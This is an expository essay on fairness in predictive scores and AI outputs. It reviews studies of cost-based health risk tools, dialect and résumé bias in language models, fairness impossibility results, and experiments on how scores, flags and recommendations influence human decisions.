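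Suppose that both groups are equally conscientious, but the test underrates one because its members describe themselves more modestly in questionnaires. The most selective recruiter should be taking about 50 people from each group, but takes 65 from the other group and only 35 from the underrated one. Fifteen people in the underrated group lose a place because of this error. Correcting the scores would be better for both them and the employer.

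If the score instead measures spreadsheet skills, and one group went to schools without computers, it may be right about every applicant. An employer who ignored it would hire people who are worse at spreadsheets. A rejected applicant could still object that people who already had worse schooling now also miss out on the job. People who accept every score can disagree about whether the employer, the state or nobody should make up for that disadvantage. Under US disparate impact law, courts have addressed part of this question by asking whether the job requires the skill and whether the employer could meet the same need in a less discriminatory way.

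The provider can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right. It has to compare them with another measure of the trait, which may have the same fault. If supervisors underrate one group, their ratings will appear to confirm a test that underrates it too. Mitchell and colleagues add that even a perfect count of crimes would reflect how a society had decided to define crime.

Errors that are equally large in both groups can matter as well. Say that 80% of the variation in scores within each group reflects real differences between people and the rest is luck. Someone with a high score has probably been a little lucky, so the best estimate of the true trait lies closer to the group's average:

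estimate = 0.8 × score + 0.2 × group average

Two applicants who both score 1 get estimates of 0.83 and 0.77 if they belong to different groups. This is statistical discrimination, which means judging individuals partly by their group because information about them is missing. It makes the estimates here more accurate on average. A provider who trains a model only for accuracy therefore rewards it for using group membership, or proxies for it, whenever the evidence about individuals is noisy.

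### Predicting cost when the hospital needs to know about illness

The best-documented case of an accurate prediction with a discriminatory effect comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial tool that hospitals use to find patients for programmes offering extra nurses and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year in the United States. The researchers had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Unusually for such studies, they could also see the tool's inputs, its scores and what it was trained to predict.

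The tool did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Anyone who checked the scores against costs would have concluded that the scores were fair.

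The researchers then compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. Their scores understated how sick they were because the health system spent less on them. A Black patient generated $1,801 less in costs per year than a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and doctors' own attitudes may all contribute to the difference.

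A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

If the tool's output had read "expected cost next year", it would have been a fairly accurate, non-evaluative description. The harm came from treating cost as a measure of need. The hospital was not solely to blame for this, because the tool's stated purpose was to identify complex health needs, and the industry normally did that by predicting cost.

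The researchers also trained three new models on the same kind of data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top-scoring 3% when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The models were otherwise similar in quality. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost therefore nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The provider chooses what the model will describe before any hospital chooses a threshold.

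Human judgement made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. Doctors saw further information about patients above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for the programme. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

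The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. When it worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%. The method and input data stayed the same, so providers can sometimes remove most of a disparity by describing something closer to what the user needs to know.

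### Traits that language models infer from dialect

Hospital costs are at least recorded. A language model that reads an applicant's writing and returns "lazy" or "intelligent" has no such record to predict, and its choice of words depends on associations in its training text.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English, without any mention of race. One set paired tweets with the same meaning, so "because they feel too real" in one version was "cus they be feelin too real" in the other. The researchers then measured how strongly each model associated the writer with adjectives such as "intelligent" or "aggressive".

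The models attached worse traits to the writers of African American English. Three of the five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 most strongly associated with the dialect ("ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid") were also among the top five that Americans chose for African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the top adjectives were all positive. A provider who tested these models only with direct questions about race would have found nothing wrong.

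Hofmann and colleagues also had the models make decisions about speakers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. When the defendant was a murderer, they chose the death sentence in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These tasks are artificial, and no court decides on a tweet alone, but they show that the difference in traits went together with a difference in verdicts.

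The usual remedies didn't help. Larger models understood the dialect better but showed stronger stereotypes about its speakers. Training with human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, improved what GPT-3.5 said about African Americans when the group was named, but didn't clearly change its associations with their dialect. One possible reason, reported in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), is that reward models, which rate answers during such training, often rate standard English above African American English and are on average 4% less accurate on texts in the latter.

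All 12 models are now old, but newer ones show a weaker form of the same pattern. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) gave ten open-weight models 260 sentences in four kinds of English and measured how likely each model was to use positive or negative words to describe the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. When the sentences were in African American English, nine of the ten models were more likely to use negative words about the speaker as a neighbour, and all ten were more likely to do so about the speaker as a roommate. For a tenant, negative words became only about 3% more likely on average, but positive ones such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" became about 20% less likely, and a landlord who reads a summary is unlikely to notice that a favourable word is missing.

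The models also associated Nigerian Pidgin with negative words, above all "foreign" for a neighbour and "corrupt" for a tenant, but standard Nigerian English often did better than standard American English. So the models don't simply penalise every sign of a Nigerian speaker. Abdullah and Orji acknowledge that the effects are small, on average only modestly larger than the differences that appear when the sentence is about liking red or blue. For a roommate who speaks Pidgin, "loud" and "quiet" both became more likely, as did some other pairs of opposites, which suggests that unfamiliar text accounts for part of the result. The study also measured the probabilities of words, and these may not carry over to the finished summaries that a landlord would read.

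### What audits with résumés find

Several research groups have given language models résumés, which is closer to how employers use the models. The cleanest method changes only the signs of identity and keeps the qualifications fixed.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 realistic résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary, list suitable jobs and write a short rationale. Each model did this both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. Male versions received higher average salary estimates than female versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. For GPT-4o-mini as a recruiter, the gap was $899 a year. Differences by race were less consistent.

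An employer who based offers on these salary estimates would pay women less, even though the estimates are not advice. The gap came both from the name, title and pronouns on the résumés and from their wording, which described men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". In a smaller test that separated the two, masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight cases, while a masculine name, title and pronouns raised it in four. The rationales also used more words about warmth and fewer about agency for women, mostly because the résumés did. A faithful summary will repeat any stereotypes that applicants or their referees have written into the text.

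Other audits differ on which groups benefit. Keita and colleagues' review cites one in which a GPT model gave higher scores to women and lower ones to Black men, and another in which realistic company details produced differences of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, who work for a freelance marketplace, had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 10,800 invented profiles of software developers against 16 projects. Changing a European man's name to a European woman's or an Arabic man's made very little difference on average. But the model weighted skills and experience differently depending on the group, so the difference could be larger for some kinds of applicant.

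In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) had models score about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, with names and other personal details removed. They counted everyone at or above a model's median score as selected. Across nine language models, the lowest impact ratio for any racial group ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, although the prompt told the models not to judge by race. Eightfold's own hiring model reached 0.96, but the researchers work for Eightfold, which sells that model, so this comparison needs independent confirmation. The résumés also weren't matched, so some of the gap may reflect real differences in how well candidates suited the jobs. Still, hiding names didn't make the scores equal, and a stricter threshold than the median could easily widen the gaps.

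The direction of the bias changes with the model, the prompt and the kind of output, so providers can't correct for it as they could for a known, stable prejudice. Tests of GPT-4o-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash also don't establish what stronger models do. A provider has to test the exact system it sells, and test it again after replacing the underlying model.

### Why one kind of fairness rules out another

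Providers of scores most often want calibration, which means that the scores match actual rates. This is useful because a score that is calibrated within every group means the same for everybody. But a score can be calibrated even if it ignores important differences between people. Suppose that half the residents of a district default on 5% of their loans and the other half on 35%. A provider who uses only the address will give them all a score of 20%, and 20% of their loans will default. A bank that lends only below 15% will reject the whole district, including the half who repay 95% of their loans. If most residents are Black, the bank has repeated redlining even though the score is calibrated.

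Better data would help those borrowers, but a second difficulty remains even with good data. It became famous through COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. *Machine Bias* (Angwin and colleagues, ProPublica, 2016) reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of White defendants had received a medium or high score. The company behind COMPAS replied that defendants with the same label reoffended at similar rates whatever their race, and both claims can be true.

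Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), showed why. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags. Then

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups reoffend at different rates, and a tool's flags are correct equally often in both and miss the same share of reoffenders, then its false positive rate must differ between them. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with 500 reoffenders in the first and 200 in the second. The tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 75% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In the first group it flags 400 people, 100 of them wrongly, which is 20% of the 500 who would not reoffend. In the second it flags 160 people, 40 of them wrongly, which is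 5% of the 800 who would not reoffend. A person who would not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

A provider might answer that flags are the trouble and that it will report only probabilities. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They asked for calibration in each group, and also for two kinds of balance: people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. Call these two averages *x* and *y*. The average score of a whole group is then *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, and calibration makes it equal to *p*:

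*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*

If *x* and *y* are the same in two groups with different values of *p*, then *x* must be 1 and *y* must be 0, which means the model predicts every case with certainty and is never wrong. Otherwise, all three conditions can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate. The proof uses no threshold, so the provider can't attribute the conflict to the user's decision.

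*From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022) offers providers a partial defence. It argues that predictions should be as accurate as possible for everyone, with errors that don't depend systematically on what a person is like, and that questions of justice belong to the rule that allocates loans or hospital places. This standard is still demanding, and the ten men who mentioned netball could complain under it. Under this division, the choice of what to predict also belongs to the allocation rule, because someone first has to decide whether places should go to the most expensive patients or to the sickest. A provider who chooses to predict cost has already made part of the decision that the article assigns to the user.

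### One predictor for many purposes

A provider with hundreds of customers would like to train one model that serves them all, whatever they want to do with it. Gopalan, Kalai, Reingold and colleagues (2022) gave this wish a precise form in *Omnipredictors*. Each user has a loss function ℓ, which says how bad an action *t* is if the outcome happens (1) or doesn't (0). Given a predicted probability *q*, the user picks the action with the smallest expected loss:

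*q* ℓ(*t*, 1) + (1 − *q*) ℓ(*t*, 0)

The model is an omnipredictor if, for every loss function in a large family, this simple step works about as well as the best model from some comparison class that a developer could have trained for that user alone. True probabilities would be enough, but surprisingly, so is the weaker property of being calibrated within a great many overlapping subgroups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced this property, multicalibration, in 2018 as a standard of fairness. It would rule out the score based only on addresses, provided that the subgroups separated the district's reliable borrowers from the others.

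This is close to a mathematical version of Jeffrey's advice to report the probability and let other people act on it. It supports one of the providers' points, that a description can serve users with very different aims without containing a recommendation.

But the guarantee covers each user's average loss over all the people scored, not how the losses are distributed among them. In the threshold example, a recruiter for whom a bad hire would be disastrous might sensibly select only the top 5%, while one with many easy jobs to fill might take the top half. The same scores can serve both recruiters equally well while producing ratios of 0.54 and 0.79. No imperfect score, including an omnipredictor's, can satisfy every standard of fairness when groups differ in their outcomes. An omnipredictor also predicts only one outcome, so a perfect omnipredictor of medical costs would help a hospital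 with any decision about costs but would still rank sick Black patients below healthier White ones.

Hu, Livni-Navon, Reingold and Yang showed in *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (2023) that one model can also serve users who later impose their own fairness constraints, such as equal selection rates, as long as the developer knew in advance which groups the constraints would refer to. A provider that wants to let customers choose the fairness standard therefore needs data about race or sex during development, even if the finished model never uses them as inputs. Prince and Schwarcz likewise suggest that the law should allow, and perhaps require, firms to collect such data, because without them nobody can check whether a neutral-looking feature serves as a proxy.

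## Do people decide more fairly when AI describes instead of recommending?

The providers' third premise is that the person who reads an output and makes the decision still judges independently of it. If so, people who receive a description from a biased system should be less likely to copy its bias than people who receive advice. The most direct test is to present the same output as a description to some people and as advice to others, as Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) did in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*.

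### The same biased output in two formats

The researchers recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts through social media and university email lists. Each person read eight summaries of calls to an imaginary crisis hotline, all about men in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers asked them to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. Either mistake can be serious, since a violent patient may injure an ambulance crew, and a police response can put a harmless patient at risk.

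The man's race and religion varied at random. The same summary might describe him as Caucasian to one reader and African-American to another, and some versions said he was Muslim while others didn't mention religion. Any difference between versions in how often people called the police therefore had to come from race, religion or chance.

Adam and colleagues then deliberately biased GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. About 2,000 short training examples were enough to make it suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. A second version suggested calling the police equally often for every demographic group. Some participants saw the output as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and others saw a descriptive flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). The flag appeared in exactly the cases where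 the model would have recommended calling the police. The two models and two formats made four groups, and a fifth group had no AI. Each group had 79 to 102 clinicians and 94 to 114 non-experts.

The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds that someone calls the police for an African-American man with the odds for a Caucasian man, or for a Muslim man with a man whose religion isn't in the summary. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If a clinician would call the police for 40 out of 100 Caucasian men, a ratio of 1.54 means about 51 out of 100 African-American men in the same situations. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values that fit the data reasonably well.

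| | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American men | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
| Non-experts, African-American men | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) |
| Non-experts, Muslim men | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

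Participants showed no significant bias against African-American or Muslim men without AI. They did when the AI gave biased recommendations, and clinical experience did little to prevent it. When the AI gave biased flags instead, participants again showed no significant bias. Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgement.

That conclusion needs a comparison between the two formats, because a significant result in one column and an insignificant one in the next can still be close together. The published intervals allow a rough calculation. The standard error of each log odds ratio is the width of its interval on the log scale divided by 3.92, and the difference between the formats is then

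*z* = (ln OR_recommendation − ln OR_flag) / √(SE²_recommendation + SE²_flag)

The evidence that flags reduced discrimination is fairly firm for religion and weaker for race. For clinicians and race, the difference is 0.319 with a standard error of 0.276, so *z* is about 1.2. If the format made no difference, *z* would fall outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time. For clinicians and religion, *z* is 2.2. For non-experts, it is 1.8 for race and 3.0 for religion, and combining the two groups gives 2.1 for race and 3.7 for religion. For clinicians alone, the interval for African-American men under flags reaches 1.65, so these data can't rule out that flags produced as much racial bias as recommendations did.

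### Flags that people mostly ignored

Adam and colleagues also measured how much an AI's suggestion to call the police raised the odds that participants would do so. An odds ratio of 1 means the suggestion had no effect.

| | Unbiased recommendation | Biased recommendation | Unbiased flag | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

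The difference between formats is much clearer here than in the first table. For the biased model, the same calculation gives a *z* of about 3.8 for clinicians and 5.2 for non-experts. So the biased flags did little harm largely because people ignored them. But flags that people ignore can't help anyone either, so a hotline would have little reason to pay for them.

Clinicians seem to be an exception, because they followed the unbiased flags (1.57) but ignored the biased ones (0.87). Providers would hope for professionals to use good descriptions and discount bad ones in this way. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have found the biased model unreasonable because its outputs favored calling the police more often overall. But each clinician saw only eight calls and one of the two models, and the difference between 1.57 and 0.87 has a *z* of just under 2. Non-experts showed no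 clear sign of following either kind of flag.

It is a little odd that the wording mattered so much. Participants knew they should call the police if the man might be violent, so a flag for violence and advice to call the police gave them practically the same information. Someone who reasoned perfectly would have responded to both the same way. Adam and colleagues think recommendations encourage people to accept the model's suggestion blindly, while flags leave them more leeway.

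The formats also differed in what participants saw when the model predicted no need for the police. The recommendation groups were told to send medical help, while the flag groups saw no message. Biased recommendations therefore gave explicit reassurance about many Caucasian men, whereas a missing flag is much easier to overlook. This difference may account for part of the flags' protection against bias. If so, a flag system that also displayed "no sign of violence" would protect less.

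Reducing an AI's influence has a clearer drawback when the AI has something useful to contribute. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an online experiment in which 35 medical providers made decisions about life-saving interventions in time-critical cases. It found no significant difference in accuracy between providers who had an AI summary of the information and those who had no AI. Adding recommendations to the summary did improve their decisions. With only 35 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the summary alone. Still, a hospital that removed the recommendations to avoid bias might also lose most of the system's benefit.

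How much flags protect against bias also depends on how people would decide without them. The hotline summaries mentioned race and religion openly; one said the man had taken no drugs or alcohol because he was a practising Muslim. Participants may have noticed this and taken care to be fair, and Adam and colleagues accept that a name, an accent or a photograph might have brought out more bias. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, which simulated a biased generative AI, all four groups of participants leaned towards gender-stereotyped traits before they saw any AI output. If such people ignored a flag, they would still have the bias they started with.

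### How closely people follow a recommendation

More evidence supports the other half of the providers' argument, that biased recommendations are dangerous. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people in the United States choose applicants for interviews. For each job, participants had up to four minutes to pick three of five men. Two of the men were White, two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and all four had similarly good work histories. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him, so each remaining trial had two picks from one group and one from the other.

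For high-status jobs such as construction manager, participants without AI picked both White applicants 49% of the time. They did so 90% of the time when the AI recommended only those two applicants, and 9% of the time when it recommended only the others. Wilson and colleagues also tested a milder bias based on the preferences of three real language models. These recommendations favoured White applicants for high-status jobs about 74% of the time, and participants favoured them 75% of the time.

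These figures make the outcome sound more extreme than it was, because every shortlist still included someone from each group. If *P* is the share of shortlists with two White applicants, a White applicant's chance of an interview is (1 + *P*)/2 and any other applicant's is (2 − *P*)/2. At 90%, the chances are 95% and 55%, an impact ratio of 0.58. The ratio is 0.71 with the milder bias and 0.99 for shortlists made without AI. Biased recommendations therefore turned nearly equal selection rates into a disparity that would concern an auditor.

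Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by them. When the AI favoured the non-White applicants for high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour White applicants than they were without AI. Hiring experience made no clear difference, but most participants had little of it, and professional recruiters with more than four minutes might do better.

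Wilson and colleagues didn't test the same preferences presented as descriptions, so their experiment doesn't show whether a profile would have been safer than a recommendation. It indicates how much a provider could gain by reducing the influence of a biased system, though there may be nothing to gain if the system is fair.

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested 50 American doctors on one case of chest pain. Half watched a video of a White man describing his symptoms, and the other half watched a video of a Black woman using the same script. The doctors answered four questions about the patient's care, then received advice from GPT-4 and could change their answers. The average score rose from 47% to 65% for the White man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman.

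The advice on the first two questions was the same whichever patient the doctor had seen, so it contained no bias for the doctors to copy. On the last two, doctors could ask GPT-4 whatever they liked. The advice improved decisions for both patients by about 18 percentage points but left the initial gap between them almost unchanged. With one case and 25 doctors per patient, the trial can't rule out smaller effects. But it suggests that a recommendation can improve decisions without adding discrimination, provided its content is fair.

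### When a bare score produces a disparity

The biased flag in the hotline experiment came from a biased model. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, studied a score much closer to what a careful provider would offer. They trained a well-calibrated model to estimate how likely arrested people were to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. The model used age, type of offence and criminal record, but not race, and gave only a percentage, without a label or advice.

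The researchers asked 554 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to make the same estimates for 25 real defendants each, and paid them more for accuracy. Everyone saw a short profile that included the defendant's race, and some also saw the score. Among defendants who did nothing wrong after release, participants rated 17.7% as high risk without the score and 14.8% with it. The rate for the model alone would have been 10.1%. Black and White defendants benefited about equally, relative to the improvement that was possible.

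Participants nevertheless used the score differently for the two groups. Green and Chen measured its influence as

influence = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*)

where *c* is the average estimate from people without the score, *t* the average from people with it, and *r* the score itself. An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it. When the score was lower than people's own estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for White ones. If people would have estimated 30% on their own and the score was 40%, the average estimate would rise to 36.8% for a Black defendant but only 35.4% for a White one.

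Participants also went above the score in 30% of their estimates for Black defendants and 22% of those for White defendants. Race didn't explain this second difference once the researchers accounted for criminal records and other features. Participants raised their estimates for people with many arrests and convictions, although the score already reflected these. Black defendants had longer records on average, so counting them twice disadvantaged Black defendants more.

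The disparity was small. Where the score raised people's estimates, it raised them by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for White defendants, and this difference was not quite statistically significant when the researchers compared averages for each defendant. Over thousands of cases, though, it could affect some people's freedom. A provider who audited only the score would miss the disparity, because it arose when people read the score.

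### A score can change how people weigh risk

A judge has to weigh risk against the freedom of a defendant who may be innocent, and a government loan officer may want to weigh it against helping people on low incomes. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether seeing a risk score changes how people weigh these considerations. Their 2,140 lay participants decided whether to release defendants before trial or approve government loans for home improvements.

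The researchers separated each decision into two stages. A person first estimates the risk, then weighs that estimate against everything else. If a score only provides information, it should affect the first stage and leave the second unchanged. Two people who both put a defendant's risk at 40% should then be equally likely to detain him, even if only one of them has seen a score.

In the experiment, scores also affected the second stage by changing how people weighed risk. In the pretrial setting, people who had seen a score responded more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan setting, those who had seen a score were more cautious at every level of risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. The scores made people's risk estimates more accurate, but the changes in how they weighed risk counteracted this benefit.

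This is strong evidence against the third premise. In the notation of Scantamburlo and colleagues, supplying the prediction *Ŷ* also altered the user's rule *d*. A likely reason is that the score quantifies only one consideration. A participant who sees "40%" next to a defendant's name has no figure for how a month in jail would affect the defendant's job or children.

Green and Chen acknowledge that lay participants in an online experiment may behave differently from judges. But Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019) found a similar problem when they tested 340 American judges in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges’ Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*. Each judge read one of four versions of the same invented case and chose between probation, jail and prison. The versions differed in whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent, and in whether the judge received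 information from a risk assessment.

The risk information made judges less likely to lock up the affluent defendant and more likely to lock up the poor one, although the other facts of the case were the same. According to Skeem and colleagues, poverty affects sentencing in two opposite ways. A judge who thinks about blame may go easier on a poor defendant because their circumstances partly excuse the crime, but a judge who thinks about future crime may see poverty as a reason to expect more of it. The risk information may have shifted judges' attention from blame to future crime.

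Poverty isn't usually a protected characteristic, although it can be a proxy for race. The experiment also used only one case, and Green and Chen note that its design can't show whether judges changed their view of how risky the poor defendant was or how much weight they gave that risk. Either way, the same facts pushed judges in opposite directions depending on who the defendant was, so a provider can't predict the effect of a description from its content alone. Records of real court decisions are a better guide to how large such effects are in practice.

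### The same patient in different words

A description can influence a decision without including a number. At a large American medical centre, 413 medical students and junior doctors each read one of two notes about an invented patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease who had come to the emergency department in severe pain. Both notes gave the same medical facts, and neither recommended a treatment. In one, the patient refused his oxygen mask and insisted that his pain was still a 10, while in the other he wasn't tolerating the mask and still had 10/10 pain.

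Readers of the first note had a worse attitude towards the patient, averaging 20.3 on a scale from 7 to 35, compared with 25.1 for readers of the neutral note. The junior doctors among them also chose weaker pain treatment, averaging 4.7 instead of 5.3 on a scale from 2 to 7. When the researchers later asked about the wording, many readers could point out the phrases that made the patient look bad, but this hadn't stopped the phrases from affecting their decisions.

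The two notes differed in about 20 places, so the effect is probably larger than a single careless phrase would produce. Some of the differences were extra details, such as the patient spending time with friends outside a McDonald's, so the experiment tested the choice of details as well as the wording. It involved no AI, and because both notes were about the same man, it didn't measure discrimination between groups. But an AI system that summarises medical records may repeat such language, just as the résumé models repeated "decisive" and "empathetic". If doctors write this way more often about Black patients, a faithful summary can lead to worse treatment for them without recommending anything.

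### Why the results differ

These experiments disagree less than they seem to. Green and Chen's measure of influence explains much of the difference. Rearranged, it says that people's average estimate or decision with the AI is a mixture of what they would have done alone, *c*, and what the AI suggests, *r*:

*t* = (1 − *w*)*c* + *wr*

Here *w* is the AI's influence. If it is the same for two groups of people, the gap between the groups becomes

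*t*₁ − *t*₂ = (1 − *w*)(*c*₁ − *c*₂) + *w*(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

Suppose hotline workers without AI would call the police for 40% of men in each of two groups, and a biased system suggests calling for 70% of one group and 30% of the other. If recommendations have an influence of 0.3, the workers will call the police for 49% and 37%, a gap of 12 percentage points. If flags have an influence of only 0.05, the figures are 41.5% and 39.5%, a gap of 2 points. This is roughly what happened in the hotline experiment, in which fair people used a biased AI.

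But when people are biased and the system is fair, recommendations lead to fairer decisions than flags. If the workers would call the police for 50% of one group and 40% of the other, and the system suggests it for 40% of both, recommendations reduce the gap from 10 percentage points to 7, and flags only to 9.5. So whether the weaker format is fairer depends on which is more biased, the user or the system.

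A parole experiment comes close to this second case. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 non-experts grant or refuse parole on their own, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. The researchers balanced the recommendations and paired each criminal history with both races and both sexes, so that a person's record did not indicate their race or sex. Participants showed significantly less racial and sex bias with the charts than when they decided on their own, but their decisions were only marginally fairer than with the balanced recommendations alone.

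Daish and colleagues generated the bias ratings in the charts with random numbers, so the charts can't have helped participants spot bad recommendations. They may just have reminded people to think about fairness. The study had 48 participants, so the result needs a larger test, but it suggests that describing the system can be useful alongside its advice about the person.

The formula with a single *w* doesn't cover *Disparate Interactions* or the judges, because in both cases the same output influenced people differently depending on whom it described. A gap can then appear even if the people were initially fair and the score is too. Replacing a recommendation with a score doesn't remove this problem, which comes from how people interpret the score.

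A description also tends to have more influence the closer it comes to answering the user's question. In Green and Chen's 2019 study, participants had to estimate a percentage, earned more for accuracy and saw a percentage on the screen. That score had an average influence of 0.61, which is far from the independence that the third premise requires. The hotline flag covered one relevant risk, but participants still had to choose between two kinds of help. A recruiter whose manager wants the most conscientious applicants will probably treat a conscientiousness score much like a recommendation, whatever the provider calls it.

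Providers can also try to reduce people's trust in a system without removing its advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes three experiments in which people classified tissue samples for an invented disease with help from a biased AI. It reports that warnings about the AI's errors made people less likely to adopt its bias. The bias concerned tissue samples, not social groups, so the result may not apply to hiring or policing. A general warning may also make people ignore correct advice, which was the drawback of the hotline flags.

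## What do judges, caseworkers and employers do with scores?

Judges risk public criticism if a defendant they release commits another crime, a pressure that volunteers assessing invented defendants in an experiment don't face. Most of the evidence on how people use scores under this kind of pressure comes from American courts. The courts' tools are mostly simple checklists, far cruder than current AI, but their simplicity makes it easier to tell which part of the output influenced a decision.

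### Turning a score into advice

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court commissioner decides soon after an arrest whether the person must deposit money to leave jail. The county tried out a pretrial scoring tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The scores alone would only describe the person, but a local table matches them to recommended conditions of release, such as cash bail or a "signature bond" (release without payment). The recommendation combines the scores with state law and local policies, values and resources, according to Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*.

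Suppose a defendant scores 3 for missing court and 4 for a new arrest. One county's table might recommend release for that combination and another's cash bail. The counties agree about the defendant's risk but differ on how much risk they will accept. In the notation of Scantamburlo and colleagues, the table is a decision rule *d*, written before the case arrived.

The cut-offs in such tables often reflect a policy goal. Kentucky's checklist gave defendants up to 24 points, with 0 to 5 counting as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. In June 2011 a new law recommended "lenient bail", meaning release without a payment, for everyone at low or moderate risk. These defendants made up 90% of cases, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. Albright (2025) calculates in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a cut-off matching the judges' existing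 practice would have recommended lenient bail only for scores below 4. The legislature wanted fewer people in jail, and it could have written a stricter recommendation using the same scores.

According to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), Virginia had lengthened sentences for violent crimes and wanted to free prison beds by keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of prison and jail. Its sentencing commission therefore set the cut-off score so that the lowest-scoring quarter of these offenders fell below it.

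### What the recommendation added in Kentucky

Scores and recommendations usually arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Kentucky is an exception. Before a 2011 law added a recommendation, officers already told judges a defendant's risk level over the phone, and the law didn't change how they calculated it. If a recommendation only passes on information, adding one should have made no difference.

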